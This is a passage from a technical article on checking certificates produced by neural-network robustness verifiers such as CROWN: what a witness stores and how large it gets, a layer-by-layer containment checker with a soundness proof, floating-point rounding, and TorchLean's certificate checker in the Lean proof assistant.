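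Sharing a slope between neurons can loosen their bounds. For example, suppose the first layer also contains ReLU(x + 1), which is always active and equals x + 1. Let one neuron of the second layer receive h1 and another h1 - (x + 1). Their true minima are 0 and -1. With slope α for h1, the backward pass gives lower bounds of -α and α - 2. The first bound is exact when α = 0, and the second when α = 1. If both neurons share a slope, their errors are α and 1 - α, which always add up to 1.

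auto_LiRPA now uses separate slopes for each target neuron by default. The use_shared_alpha option makes the neurons of a layer share one set of slopes, which saves memory in very large models but loosens the bounds slightly. MathWorks documents a similar option for α,β-CROWN, also off by default.

Another auto_LiRPA default, which affects the witness more, is to optimize slopes only for the final bound and leave the hidden intervals unchanged. If those intervals come from CROWN with the adaptive rule, each hidden neuron has the same slope, either 0 or 1, for all hidden targets. One bit per neuron then records the hidden slopes completely, without the ambiguities of a named rule.

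Luna stores slopes sparsely, creating them only for unstable neurons and only when a backward pass first reaches the neuron. It keeps lower-bound and upper-bound slopes separate, and its two-level storage lets it optimize hidden and output passes together. TorchLean has a simpler format for α,β-CROWN results, which LeanDojo's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta* describes. Each file has one vector of slopes per node of the network, alongside that node's linear bounds.

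Some parts of a witness are already easy to export. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* page documents a function that saves the intervals of all layers and an option that returns the coefficient matrices the user asks for. A later run can reuse slopes from an earlier one, but the page lists no function for saving them to a file.

auto_LiRPA's options for importing intervals cannot replace a checker. The `interm_bounds` option uses the user's intervals without recomputing them. The `reference_bounds` option recomputes them but keeps the tighter of the two. Given the false interval [-0.5, 0.2] for z, it would compute the correct upper limit of 0.5 but keep 0.2. A checker must instead reject the stored interval when its own is wider.

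### Sizes for a network with 2.9 million parameters

The example network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, and 10 outputs. Zhong and colleagues tested networks of this size. The figures below are calculated from the layer widths, assuming 32 bits per number and, as the worst case, that every hidden neuron is unstable.

| Content | Numbers | Size |
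|---|---|---|
| network parameters | 2,913,290 | 11.65 MB |
| hidden intervals | 6,144 | 25 kB |
| slopes for the output passes, nine rival classes | 27,648 | 111 kB |
| slopes for hidden targets, shared within each target layer | 6,144 | 25 kB |
| slopes for hidden targets, all separate | 6,291,456 | 25 MB |
| matrix products of the hidden passes | 5,308,416 | 21 MB |

Each of the 3,072 hidden neurons has two limits, which gives 6,144 numbers for the intervals. For the slopes, count the ReLUs that each pass crosses. A pass from layer 2 crosses 1,024 of them and a pass from layer 3 crosses 2,048, while a pass from layer 1 crosses none. Each layer has 1,024 targets and each target needs two passes, so the number of separate slopes is

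2 × 1,024 × (1,024 + 2,048) = 6,291,456.

The record is then more than twice as large as the network. In general, L hidden layers of d neurons each require L(L - 1)d² separate slopes. This is L times the number of weights between those layers, (L - 1)d², so the imbalance grows with depth. Sharing slopes within each target layer reduces their number to L(L - 1)d.

The matrix products follow a similar pattern. A pass from layer k multiplies its coefficients by the weight matrices of layers k - 1 down to 1, and each product has one row per target and one column per neuron in the layer it reaches. Layer 2 contributes one product that is 784 columns wide, and layer 3 contributes two, with 1,024 and 784 columns:

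2 × 1,024 × (784 + 1,024 + 784) = 5,308,416.

This count leaves out the ReLU steps between the products, which the checker can redo entry by entry with little computation. By the same method, a transcript in the style of Zhong and colleagues, with the results of the ReLU steps and the signed parts of each matrix, would contain nearly 30 million numbers and take up more than 100 MB. The network's owner publishes the cryptographic proof instead of this transcript, and the proof takes up 17 MB for a ReLU network of this size.

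In practice the number of slopes will be smaller, because only unstable neurons need them. If a tenth of the neurons in every layer are unstable, each backward pass needs a tenth of the slopes. If IBP already shows that the other nine tenths are stable, the checker can confirm their intervals with a quick forward calculation, so they don't need backward passes of their own. Luna handles such neurons in the same way. Together, these savings reduce the 6.3 million slopes by a factor of 100, to about 63,000, or 0.25 MB. The reduction will usually be smaller, because IBP gets looser with depth, and if proving a neuron stable takes a backward pass, that pass still needs slopes.

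Convolutional networks need a larger witness relative to their parameter count, because they reuse a small set of weights at many positions, but each position has its own neuron and its own slopes. Base, one of the networks for colour photographs in Wang and colleagues' experiments, has about 106,000 parameters. Its second layer has 1,024 neurons that each read up to 128 values, and its third layer has 100 neurons that each read all 1,024 outputs of the second layer. These connections alone could require about 470,000 separate slopes.

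The intervals and slopes depend on the input region, so each image needs its own witness. For 100 images, separate slopes would take 2.5 GB. With slopes shared within each target layer, the slopes and intervals for one image take about 160 kB, and 100 images take 16 MB. Most of that space is for the nine output passes.

### Ways to shrink the record

For each target, the witness can store one slope instead of two for each neuron in the layer just below, without changing either bound. A pass uses a neuron's slope only where the neuron takes its lower line, and the two passes for a target use opposite lines in that layer, so at most one of them needs the slope. The sign of the weight shows which one. In the 2.9-million-parameter network, this removes a third of the separate slopes, or about 8 MB. In layers further below, the coefficient signs may differ between the two passes, so both may need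 a slope for the same neuron.

Sharing slopes within a layer shrinks the witness far more, and the only drawbacks are looser intervals and a looser final bound. The producer must either optimize with shared slopes or recompute the intervals afterwards, because intervals computed with separate slopes may fail the containment test when the slopes are shared. Sharing makes sense when the final bound is well above zero. If the proof succeeds only narrowly, the producer can keep separate slopes for a few important targets and share the rest.

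The producer can also store slopes with fewer bits, since every value between 0 and 1 is sound. With one byte per slope, the separate slopes take 6.3 MB instead of 25 MB, and no slope changes by more than about 0.002. One bit per slope takes about 0.8 MB but allows only 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues restrict slopes to these two values in their basic ReLU check, although they note that the method extends to the whole range. As with sharing, the producer must choose the coarser slopes before computing the intervals it stores.

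Rounding intervals outward means rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. This is useful mainly because the producer and the checker may round differently during their calculations, and a small margin keeps the containment test from failing because of a difference in the last digit. Rounding to 16 bits per limit also shrinks the intervals from 25 kB to 12 kB, but that saving is small compared with the size of the slopes. If zero is one of the permitted values, outward rounding can't make a stable neuron unstable, since a non-negative lower limit never rounds to a negative one.

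The producer has to round in layer order, though. Suppose it stores [-1.1, 1.1] for both x and -x in the example network. The chords of h1 and h2 then add up to 1.1, and the recomputed upper limit of z is 0.6. The checker would reject a stored limit of 0.5, even though it is true. Storing 0.6 instead lowers the final bound from c - 0.5 to c - 0.6. In this network, the final bound falls by exactly as much as rounding widens the first-layer intervals on each side.

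**The witness can store just one limit for a stable neuron** because the neuron's relaxation lines depend only on its sign. An active neuron needs a lower limit of at least 0, and an inactive one needs an upper limit of at most 0. Omitting the other limit saves 4 bytes, and it also lets the checker skip a whole backward pass and the witness leave out the slopes for that pass. This loses no tightness in CROWN's own passes, but IBP needs both limits of an active neuron to bound the next layer. IBP doesn't need the lower limit of an inactive neuron, since the output is 0.

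**Omitting intervals that no used line needs** is possible because the lower line of a ReLU is valid for every z. It works best in the last hidden layer, where the final passes compute only lower bounds. To prove that a classifier keeps its label, the checker bounds the correct class's score minus each of the nine rival scores. A neuron in the last hidden layer takes its lower line in all nine passes if its weight into the correct class is at least as large as its weights into the other nine. If the weights were in random order, this would hold for one neuron in ten, or about 100 of the 1,024. Omitting their intervals removes less than 1 kB from the witness, but it also removes about 1.7 MB of separate slopes used to bound these neurons and avoids about 200 backward passes in the checker.

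The witness can omit almost nothing from the other hidden layers of a fully connected network, because confirming both limits of even one neuron requires the upper lines of nearly all neurons in the layer below.

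## Re-checking the bounds layer by layer

A checker that receives slopes and intervals repeats each backward pass once with the stored slopes and compares the result with the stored interval, so it doesn't have to search for anything.

### The algorithm

1. Read the network, the input region and the property from trusted files. Treat each weight as the exact real number that its bits represent. If a limit of the input region has no exact binary form, as 0.1 has none, round it outward.
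2. Test every slope in the witness, and continue only if 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.
3. For each hidden layer k, and for each neuron in it:
   - build relaxation lines for all neurons in layers 1 to k - 1, using their stored intervals and the slopes stored for this target;
   - run one backward pass for the lower limit and one for the upper limit;
   - concretize both results over the input region, which gives a recomputed interval [l′, u′];
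   - apply the containment test to the stored interval [l, u], and continue only if l ≤ l′ and u′ ≤ u.
4. Run a backward pass for the output y, using all stored intervals and the slopes stored for the output. Accept the property if the resulting lower bound is greater than 0.

VNN-COMP distributes networks as ONNX files and properties as VNN-LIB files, according to *TorchLean* (2026), the paper on the Lean library of that name. A checker for competition instances would read both files in step 1.

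Steps 2 and 3 should specify when to continue rather than when to reject. A floating-point variable can hold NaN, a marker for an undefined result, and ordering comparisons with NaN are false. A program that rejects a slope when α < 0 or α > 1 would therefore accept NaN.

Here is how the algorithm treats five witnesses for the example network at c = 0.6, each with slope 1 for both h1 and h2:

| Stored for x and -x | Stored for z | Recomputed for z | Containment tests | Final bound |
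|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-1, 1] | [-0.5, 0.5] | [-0.5, 0.5] | all pass | 0.1 |
| [-1, 1] | [-0.6, 0.6] | [-0.5, 0.5] | all pass | 0.05 |
| [-1, 1] | [-0.5, 0.9] | [-0.5, 0.5] | all pass | -0.043 |
| [-1, 1] | [-0.5, 0.2] | [-0.5, 0.5] | z fails | none |
| [-1, 0.5] | [-0.5, 1/6] | [-0.5, 1/6] | x and -x fail | none |

The interval [-0.6, 0.6] is wider than necessary but true. Its chord is 0.5z + 0.3, which gives

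y ≥ 0.3 - 0.5z = 0.55 - 0.5(h1 + h2) ≥ 0.05,

so the proof still succeeds. The interval [-0.5, 0.9] is also true, but its chord is too high to prove the property, and the checker answers "unknown". The interval [-0.5, 0.2] is the false one from the earlier example, and the checker rejects it because the recomputed upper limit, 0.5, lies outside.

In the last row, the test for z passes, since 1/6 follows from the false first-layer intervals. The checker still rejects the witness because the recomputed intervals for x and -x are both [-1, 1].

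### Why passing every test is enough

The following theorem justifies the algorithm. Suppose every slope lies between 0 and 1, and every stored interval contains the interval recomputed from the stored intervals of earlier layers. Then, for every input in the region, the value entering each hidden neuron lies in its stored interval, and the output is at least the final bound.

The proof is by induction over the layers. A neuron in the first layer is a linear function of the input, so its backward pass crosses no ReLU, and concretization gives its exact range over the box. The stored interval contains that range, so it is valid.

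Now assume that all stored intervals in layers 1 to k - 1 are valid. For any input x in the region, the value entering each earlier neuron lies in its stored interval, so both of that neuron's relaxation lines are correct at this value. Each ReLU step in the backward pass then replaces a neuron by a line on the correct side, and each substitution of a linear layer is exact. The recomputed interval for a neuron in layer k therefore contains the neuron's value at x, and so does the stored interval, which contains the recomputed one. This holds for every x in the region, so every stored interval in layer k is valid. After the last hidden layer, the same argument applied to y shows that the final bound holds.

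The proof holds however the producer found its intervals, but it assumes that the rules for lines and substitution are correct. A mistake in those rules would affect every witness. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, present ProveSound, a tool that automatically checks such rules. A verifier's rules are written in a small special-purpose language, and ProveSound uses an automated logic solver to check whether valid bounds on a neuron's inputs always lead to valid bounds on the neuron. This is the induction step of the theorem, for networks of any architecture. The complete rules of DeepPoly take 20 lines in this language. ProveSound checks the mathematics but not the code that implements it, so a witness is still needed.

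The same language lets a user end a backward pass before it reaches the input. A checker can do this too, by concretizing over an earlier layer's stored intervals, which the induction has already covered. Stopping early saves work but can make a proof fail. In the example, stopping at z gives y ≥ 0.1, from y ≥ 0.35 - 0.5z and z ≤ 0.5. Stopping one step later, at y ≥ 0.6 - 0.5h1 - 0.5h2 with h1 and h2 each in [0, 1], gives only y ≥ -0.4, because x no longer cancels.

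### Checking layers in parallel

Step 3 lists the layers in order, but with stored intervals the checker can also test them all at once. The theorem allows this because the test for layer k shows that if the stored intervals of layers 1 to k - 1 are valid, then those of layer k are valid too. Once all the tests have passed, it follows by induction that the stored intervals of every layer are valid. In the network with 2.9 million parameters, the passes for all 6,144 hidden limits could run on separate processors.

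The drawback is that a passed test confirms its interval only if the earlier intervals it uses are correct. If a test in layer 2 fails, the intervals of layer 1 may still be confirmed, but every passed test in layer 3 or later may rest on a false claim, like the test for z in the last row of the table. A checker could try to repair the witness by replacing the failed interval with one wide enough to contain both versions. It would then have to repeat the later tests that used the interval, and some might fail.

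The argument also requires each test to use only claims about earlier layers. If the test of neuron A's interval could use neuron B's interval, and the test of B's interval could use A's, both intervals might pass even though they are false.

### Networks with skip connections

Many networks are not simple chains of layers. In a residual network, for example, a skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Verifiers describe such networks as computation graphs, in which each node is one operation and arrows show which results it uses. The arrows never form a loop, so the nodes can always be listed in topological order, with each node after those whose results it uses.

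The theorem still holds if "in an earlier layer" is replaced with "earlier in the list". The checker should derive the order from the trusted network file. If it took the order from the witness, it would first have to test that no node precedes one of its own inputs.

The backward pass needs one change because a node may now influence the target along several paths. The pass must add up the coefficients from all the nodes that use a node's result before it propagates back through that node. It counts how many of these contributions are still missing and proceeds when the count reaches zero. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended the pass to general computation graphs, and Li and colleagues give the full procedure.

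Adding a skip connection to the example network shows why the pass should wait. Let the output be y = 0.6 - h3 + 0.5h1, so that h1 influences y both directly and through h3. After the chord of h3, the pass has

y ≥ 0.6 - 0.5h1 - 0.5h2 + 0.5h1 = 0.6 - 0.5h2.

The two coefficients of h1 cancel. The chord of h2 then gives y ≥ 0.35 + 0.25x, and the bound is 0.1, which is the true minimum. If the pass relaxed h1 separately for each path, it would use the chord for the coefficient -0.5 and the lower line, with slope 1, for +0.5. The sum would be y ≥ 0.1 + 0.5x, and the bound would fall to -0.4, which is still sound but no longer proves the property.

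### Testing a single relaxation line

So far the checker has built every line itself. If the witness supplies lines, as it may for a sigmoid, the checker has to confirm that each one stays on the correct side of the activation function over the whole stored interval. For common activation functions, checking a few points is enough to confirm this.

The gap between a ReLU and a linear bound is linear on each side of zero, so its smallest value over [l, u] must occur at l, at u or, if the interval contains it, at 0. An upper bound only needs to be checked at l and u, because the ReLU is convex and can't rise above a line between two points where it lies on or below it. A lower bound must also be checked at 0 if the interval contains it. For example, the line 0.5z + 0.5 meets the ReLU at both ends of [-1, 1] but is 0.5 above it at 0, so it is not a valid lower bound.

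Zhong and colleagues' cryptographic system PANDA uses a stricter test, which requires the upper line to equal the ReLU at both ends of the interval, so only the chord passes. This would be awkward in floating-point arithmetic. For example, the chord for [-0.5, 0.2] has slope 2/7, which has no exact binary form, and rounding the slope down would put the line below the ReLU at u. An ordinary checker can round the slope up, compute the intercept from the rounded slope, and round the intercept up too. The resulting line is slightly above the chord over the whole interval, so it is still valid.

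Sigmoid and tanh need more care because they curve. Both rise everywhere, bending upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. Their steepest slope, B, is at 0, and equals 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. For any slope a strictly between 0 and B, there are exactly two *tangency points*, z₁ < 0 < z₂, where the curve σ has slope a. When a = B, both points are at 0.

By Zhong and colleagues' four-point lemma, an upper line h(z) = az + b with a > 0 is valid on [l, u] if and only if h is at least σ at l, at u and at every tangency point inside [l, u]. This is because the gap h - σ is smallest on the interval either at an end or where its derivative, a - σ′, is zero, which happens only at z₁ and z₂. For a lower line, h must be at most σ at the same points.

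The line h(z) = 0.762z meets the tanh curve at -1, 0 and 1 (up to the rounding of 0.762). The line and the curve have the same slope at the tangency points, about -0.534 and 0.534. Only -0.534 lies in [-1, 0], and the line is 0.082 above the curve there, so it is a valid upper line on that interval. On [-1, 1], a test of the ends alone would accept the line, but it fails the lemma's test because it is 0.082 below the curve at 0.534.

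The lemma requires the checker to decide whether each tangency point lies inside the interval. This is easy for a program that can see l and u. In PANDA the intervals derive from secret weights, and revealing which case applies would leak information about them. Zhong and colleagues therefore prove a version without case distinctions. For slopes up to B, an upper line is valid if all of these conditions hold:

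- h(l) ≥ σ(l) and h(u) ≥ σ(u);
- h(z₁) ≥ σ(z₁);
- (u - z₂)(h(z₂) - σ(z₂)) ≥ 0.

The second condition covers z₁ wherever it lies. The product in the third condition covers z₂. If z₂ is inside the interval and below u, the first factor is positive, so the second factor can't be negative. If z₂ equals u, the test at the upper end already covers it.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When z₂ lies above u, the first factor is negative, so the product requires the line to be at or below the curve at z₂, even though z₂ is outside the interval and doesn't affect whether the bound is valid. The chord of tanh on [-1, 0] meets this requirement because it is 0.082 below the curve at z₂. Raising the chord by 0.1 gives a looser but still valid upper line on [-1, 0]. That line is 0.018 above the curve at z₂, so the product is negative and the line fails the test.

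Zhong and colleagues prove that the lines CROWN selects always satisfy the conditions. If a producer rounds its lines upward for safety, they may fail the conditions, because the chord can pass arbitrarily close to the curve at z₂. An ordinary checker doesn't need to keep anything secret, so it should use the version with cases.

A computer can usually find tangency points only approximately, but the error is small and easy to bound. Zhong and colleagues show that if the average slopes of the curve over [z₀ - δ, z₀] and [z₀, z₀ + δ] lie on opposite sides of the line's slope a, then some tangency point is within δ of z₀. The gap h - σ has zero slope at a tangency point, so its value at z₀ differs by at most Mδ²/2, where M is the largest rate at which the slope of σ changes. For tanh, M is about 0.77. With δ = 10⁻⁴, if the line clears the curve by 4 × 10⁻⁹ at z₀, it also clears it at the tangency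 point.

### Containment or equality up to a tolerance

Numerical software often tests for approximate equality because two programs rarely produce identical floating-point numbers. But requiring stored and recomputed intervals to agree within a small tolerance τ would make the checker reject some valid intervals and accept some invalid ones. Suppose τ = 0.01 and the recomputed interval is [-0.5, 0.5]. The checker would reject the harmless interval [-0.6, 0.6] because its endpoints differ by 0.1. It would also accept [-0.5, 0.49], which excludes values that z actually takes.

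That second error invalidates the theorem. The induction step shows that a neuron's value lies in the recomputed interval, and therefore in the stored interval that contains it. If the stored interval may be narrower by τ, the value can fall outside it, and the next layer's relaxation lines may then be invalid at that value.

In the example network, [-0.5, 0.49] makes the final bound too high by about 0.005. If the upper limits for x and -x are also 0.01 below their recomputed values, the error doubles to about 0.01, although each discrepancy is still within the tolerance.

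In deeper networks it can grow much faster. Let eₖ be the greatest distance by which a value in layer k can lie outside its stored interval, and let A be an upper limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients with which any pass crosses one layer. By the error formula from the discussion of false certificates, the recomputed limits of a layer are wrong by at most A times the sum of all earlier e's, and the tolerance adds another τ:

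e₁ ≤ τ, eₖ₊₁ ≤ τ + A(e₁ + … + eₖ).

The largest values this permits are eₖ = τ(1 + A)ᵏ⁻¹. For L hidden layers, the final bound is then wrong by at most

τ((1 + A)ᴸ - 1).

With τ = 10⁻⁶, A = 10 and six hidden layers, the formula allows an error of 1.77, which is useless as a guarantee. Actual errors are normally far smaller, but a checker can't rely on that and still prove the bounds. In the example network, where A = 2 and L = 2, the formula allows an error of 0.08 at τ = 0.01, while the actual error is about 0.01.

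The remedy is to allow slack only outward, so that a stored interval may be wider than the recomputed one but never narrower. *TorchLean* does this when it checks interval bound propagation, but its CROWN check compares values after rounding them to a common grid. If a checker has to tolerate small discrepancies, it can widen every stored interval by τ before it builds any lines, and apply the containment test to the widened intervals. The theorem then holds for those intervals.

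A fixed τ may be too small in later layers, however, so it is usually better for the producer to add the slack in layer order, as with outward rounding. Widening every interval in the example network by 10⁻⁶ on each side this way lowers the final bound by only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

### Rounding errors in the checker

The theorem assumes that the checker recomputes the intervals exactly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes rounding in the certifier's calculation from rounding in the network's execution, either of which can invalidate a certificate.

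In the checker, most rounding happens in long sums of products. Murray uses a standard error model for these. A computed sum of n products differs from the exact one by at most γ times the sum of the absolute products, where

γ = (1 + η)ⁿ - 1

and η is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. (A tiny extra term covers products close to zero, and the model assumes that no number becomes too large for the format.) For n = 1,024, γ is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ in 32 bits and 10⁻¹³ in 64 bits. If the absolute products add up to 100, the error is at most 0.006 or 10⁻¹¹ respectively.

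If uncorrected, these rounding errors act like a tolerance in the unsafe direction. A recomputed upper limit may come out slightly too low, in which case the containment test accepts a stored limit that is also slightly too low, and the error carries into later layers. The growth formula applies again, with the rounding error of one pass in place of τ.

One way to prevent this is directed rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that interval arithmetic with this rounding encloses the floating-point result of a calculation when both use the same order of operations. The paper also shows that a single rounding direction for the whole calculation isn't enough. Multiplying by a negative number turns a value that is too low into one that is too high, and backward passes contain many negative coefficients. PyTorch, which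 many verifiers are built on, doesn't let users control the rounding direction. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* points out that the verifier PyRAT uses directed rounding on ordinary processors but can't guarantee it on graphics processors, where it relies on PyTorch.

The other way is to calculate with ordinary rounding and allow for a proven error limit afterwards. Murray's formula suits this well because it holds for any order of summation, and graphics processors may sum in different orders. It applies directly to concretization, where the checker subtracts the limit from each lower bound and adds it to each upper bound.

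Errors in the coefficients need one more step, because the pass goes on to multiply them by further matrices. Suppose rounding gives a coefficient â that differs from the exact value a by at most e, and the stored interval shows that |h| ≤ H. Then

a·h ≥ â·h - eH.

The checker continues with â and subtracts eH from the constant d, or adds eH for an upper bound. This step uses only the stored interval of an earlier layer, so the induction still works.

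With either method, if the earlier stored intervals hold in exact arithmetic, passing the containment test shows that the current one does too, so no hidden error passes to the next layer. Accumulated rounding adds width, which can make the check reject a valid witness but can't make it accept a false one.

Exact fractions would remove the problem, but they are slow. Murray found that one step of his own method, which bounds how strongly a weight matrix can stretch a vector, ran orders of magnitude faster in 64-bit arithmetic with tracked errors than in exact fractions. At 32 bits, the slack can be too large. GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's models because of that accounting. PANDA always rounds down when it rescales its integers, which is the unsafe direction for an upper limit, and Zhong and colleagues say they have not established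 that its constraints are numerically sound. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which concerns the stability of control systems, has a useful rule that ordinary floating-point arithmetic may reject a candidate, but only an outward-rounded bound may accept one. For a CROWN checker, 64-bit numbers with outward slack seem the sensible default.

### Rounding errors in the network

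Even a checker that makes no rounding errors proves a statement about the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Murray tested whether this difference matters, using a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. Unlike CROWN, the certifier bounds how fast the network's output can change and multiplies this rate by the size of the perturbation.

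On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the perturbation sizes normally used for these networks, a search of real images found none.

Murray then altered the networks as an attacker might. In the handwritten-digit classifier, Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This barely changes the network in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave large rounding errors after they cancel. The altered classifier was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of the approved images Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The other two networks, altered in the same way, had 204 and 370 such false certificates.

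A CROWN checker that assumes exact arithmetic would be vulnerable to the same trick. But the trick requires control over the weights, so the danger is mostly theoretical for an ordinary network from a trusted source.

Murray's solution is to bound how far the rounded network can depart from the exact one. Let Dₖ be a limit on this difference after layer k. It starts at D₀ = 0 and follows

Dₖ = gₖDₖ₋₁ + fₖ,

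where gₖ is slightly more than the most by which layer k's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and fₖ is the rounding error that the layer adds itself. The term fₖ grows with the size of the values entering the layer. Murray bounds these from the weights and the input region, but notes that any valid limits will do, so a CROWN checker could take them from its confirmed intervals.

The result is a limit E on the rounding error in the output. Murray's certifier has to subtract such a limit twice, because it starts from a rounded output at the centre of the region and certifies rounded outputs elsewhere. A CROWN bound holds for the exact network across the whole region, so one subtraction is enough. In step 4, the checker therefore tests whether the final bound B satisfies B > E instead of B > 0.

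## TorchLean: a checker for CROWN certificates in a proof assistant

The induction proof covers the layer-by-layer checking algorithm, but a program that implements the algorithm can still have bugs. A proof assistant can reduce this risk. It lets people write definitions and theorems in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of their proofs. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so its users can write a checker, run it and prove theorems about it in one system.

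TorchLean, a neural-network library for the Lean proof assistant, includes a checker for CROWN certificates. Its first public version came out in May 2026, according to the release log (TorchLean, 2026). Huan Zhang, the first author of the original CROWN paper, also co-wrote the paper *TorchLean*.

Proof assistants were used in network verification before TorchLean. In 2023, Brucker and Stell presented tools for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that import networks and prove properties of them. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* describes a checker for certificates from the verifier Marabou. These certificates use Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that any system of linear constraints without a solution has a weighted combination that is plainly contradictory. The certificate supplies the weights, so the checker only has to add up the constraints. An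 earlier checker for these certificates was written in C++, and both its code and its floating-point precision were open to doubt. The newer one is therefore written in Imandra and formally proved correct there. TorchLean's certificates contain CROWN's linear bounds instead.

### The node certificate

TorchLean represents a network as a graph whose nodes are operations on whole layers, such as a linear layer or a ReLU. A node certificate is a JSON text file, and LeanDojo documents five fields:

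- `ctx` names the input node and gives its number of coordinates.
- `ibp` holds a box for each node, meaning a lower and an upper limit for every neuron in it.
- `crown` holds two linear functions of the network input for each node, one below its values and one above, each stored as a matrix and a vector of constants.
- `alpha` holds the slopes of the lower relaxation lines at each ReLU node.
- `beta` holds an optional phase vector for each ReLU node, in which -1 marks a neuron as inactive, 1 as active and 0 as undecided.

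Here β is only a label, unlike the multiplier β in β-CROWN. Lean reads the weights from a separate store that belongs to the network, not from the file.

For the example network at c = 0.6, with slope 1 everywhere, the boxes and linear bounds are:

| Node | Box | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| x | [-1, 1] | x and x |
| input to h1 | [-1, 1] | x and x |
| input to h2 | [-1, 1] | -x and -x |
| h1 | [0, 1] | x and 0.5x + 0.5 |
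| h2 | [0, 1] | -x and -0.5x + 0.5 |
| z | [-0.5, 1.5] | -0.5 and 0.5 |
| h3 | [0, 1.5] | -0.5 and 0.75 |
| y | [-0.9, 0.6] | -0.15 and 1.1 |

The linear bounds take up nearly all the space because each neuron needs two coefficients for every input coordinate. For the 2.9-million-parameter network, they amount to 10.9 million numbers. Lean can compute all of them from the weights, boxes and slopes, so storing them is mainly useful for finding the first node where the producer's calculation differs from Lean's.

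### Checking one node

TorchLean's *Verification* describes the check. Lean goes through the nodes in topological order. For each one, it reads the linear bounds of the node's inputs from the file and the weights from the store, then computes the node's own linear bounds. It accepts the node if these match the bounds in the file to within a small tolerance. It rejects the file if a shape, number or phase is wrong.

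For h3 in the table, the box for z is [-0.5, 1.5], so the upper line is the chord 0.75z + 0.375. The linear bounds for z include z ≤ 0.5, and substituting this into the chord gives h3 ≤ 0.75, which is the stored bound. The next node then has y ≥ 0.6 - 0.75 = -0.15.

This calculation runs forwards through the network. A backward pass adds up all of a neuron's effects on the target before replacing the neuron with a line. The forward calculation has to fix both lines for a neuron before later layers combine it with anything else, which can loosen the result. Suppose two neurons in the second layer receive h1 + 1 and h1 + 2. Both are always active, so the second exceeds the first by exactly 1. In a backward pass for the difference, h1 cancels and the bound is 1. The forward calculation subtracts the upper function of the first neuron from the lower function of the second, which gives (α - 0.5)x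 + 0.5. Even the best slope, α = 0.5, gives a bound of only 0.5. So a producer can't just copy the results of its backward passes into the `crown` field. It has to recompute the linear bounds in TorchLean's way, and the proof may fail at that point.

At a ReLU node, Lean first compares the phase vector with the boxes. If a neuron's box is [-1, 2] and the file gives phase 1, Lean rejects it, because an active neuron needs a lower limit of at least 0. It also rejects phase -1, because the upper limit is above 0. With phase 0, it uses the chord, with slope 2/3, as the upper line and a line with slope α as the lower line. For a neuron with box [0.3, 2], phase 1 passes and Lean uses the exact rule ReLU(z) = z.

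A phase of 1 or -1 that passes this test adds no information, since the box already implies it. The test also relies on the box being correct. If the neuron really ranges over [-1, 2] but the file gives [0, 2], phase 1 wrongly passes.

If the file omits the slopes, Lean uses a default. According to TorchLean's *α-CROWN transfer step (graph dialect)*, this default is 1 when u > -l and 0 otherwise. CROWN's adaptive rule differs only when u = -l, where it gives 1. Both first-layer neurons in the example network have u = -l. If a producer followed CROWN's rule and omitted the slopes, it would store x as the lower function of h1. Lean would compute 0 instead, and the certificate would fail.

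### The checker takes the boxes from the file

*TorchLean* states in Appendix E that Lean independently replays every claim in a certificate. However, the replay it defines for CROWN certificates outputs only linear bounds and takes the boxes as part of its input. The documentation generated from the source code supports this narrower reading. According to LeanDojo, the checker returns true exactly when the stored linear bounds agree with the recomputed ones. TorchLean's *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)* describes the boxes used in the phase test as "trusted-for-this-theorem".

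So this checker, used alone, would accept the false certificate from the earlier example. With c = 0.4 and the box [-0.5, 0.2] for z, the recomputed bound of 0.114 matches the stored one, although the property is false.

TorchLean has a second checker that closes the gap. TorchLean's *IBPNodeCert* recomputes every box from the boxes of the node's inputs by interval bound propagation and compares it with the stored one. If a user runs both checkers on the same boxes, nothing in the bound chain rests on the producer's word. But the second checker accepts only the boxes that IBP gives. For three possible boxes for z, at c = 0.6, the results are:

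| Box for z | Final bound | CROWN check | IBP check |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-0.5, 1.5], from IBP | -0.15 | passes | passes |
| [-0.5, 0.5], from CROWN | 0.1 | passes | fails |
| [-0.5, 0.2], false | 0.314 | passes | fails |

In the middle row, the box is true and the proof is correct, but the IBP checker rejects the box, as it does the false one. The box that passes both checks gives a negative bound, so there is no proof.

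In return, the IBP check takes much less computation. In the 2.9-million-parameter network, recomputing all the hidden intervals with IBP takes about 5.8 million multiplications, compared with about 5.4 billion for backward passes if every neuron needs both passes.

Tighter boxes seem easy to get from the same certificate. It already contains the linear bounds -0.5 ≤ z ≤ 0.5, and Lean confirms them before it reaches h3. If Lean also concretized these bounds over the input region and required the stored box to contain the result, it would accept [-0.5, 0.5] and reject [-0.5, 0.2]. This is the containment test with forward linear bounds in place of backward passes. The forward bounds can be looser, so some intervals from backward passes would still fail, but the checker could use boxes tighter than IBP's without leaving them unchecked.

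The boxes matter even more for operations that the CROWN step doesn't cover. That step has rules for linear layers, ReLUs, sums over a node's entries, and a few operations that only pass values on or rearrange them. For any other node, it uses the stored box as a pair of constant bounds. This includes sigmoid, tanh, and the addition of two nodes, which residual networks need for skip connections. At such a node, the CROWN check compares one part of the file with another, and only the IBP check checks the numbers against the network.

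### What Lean has proved

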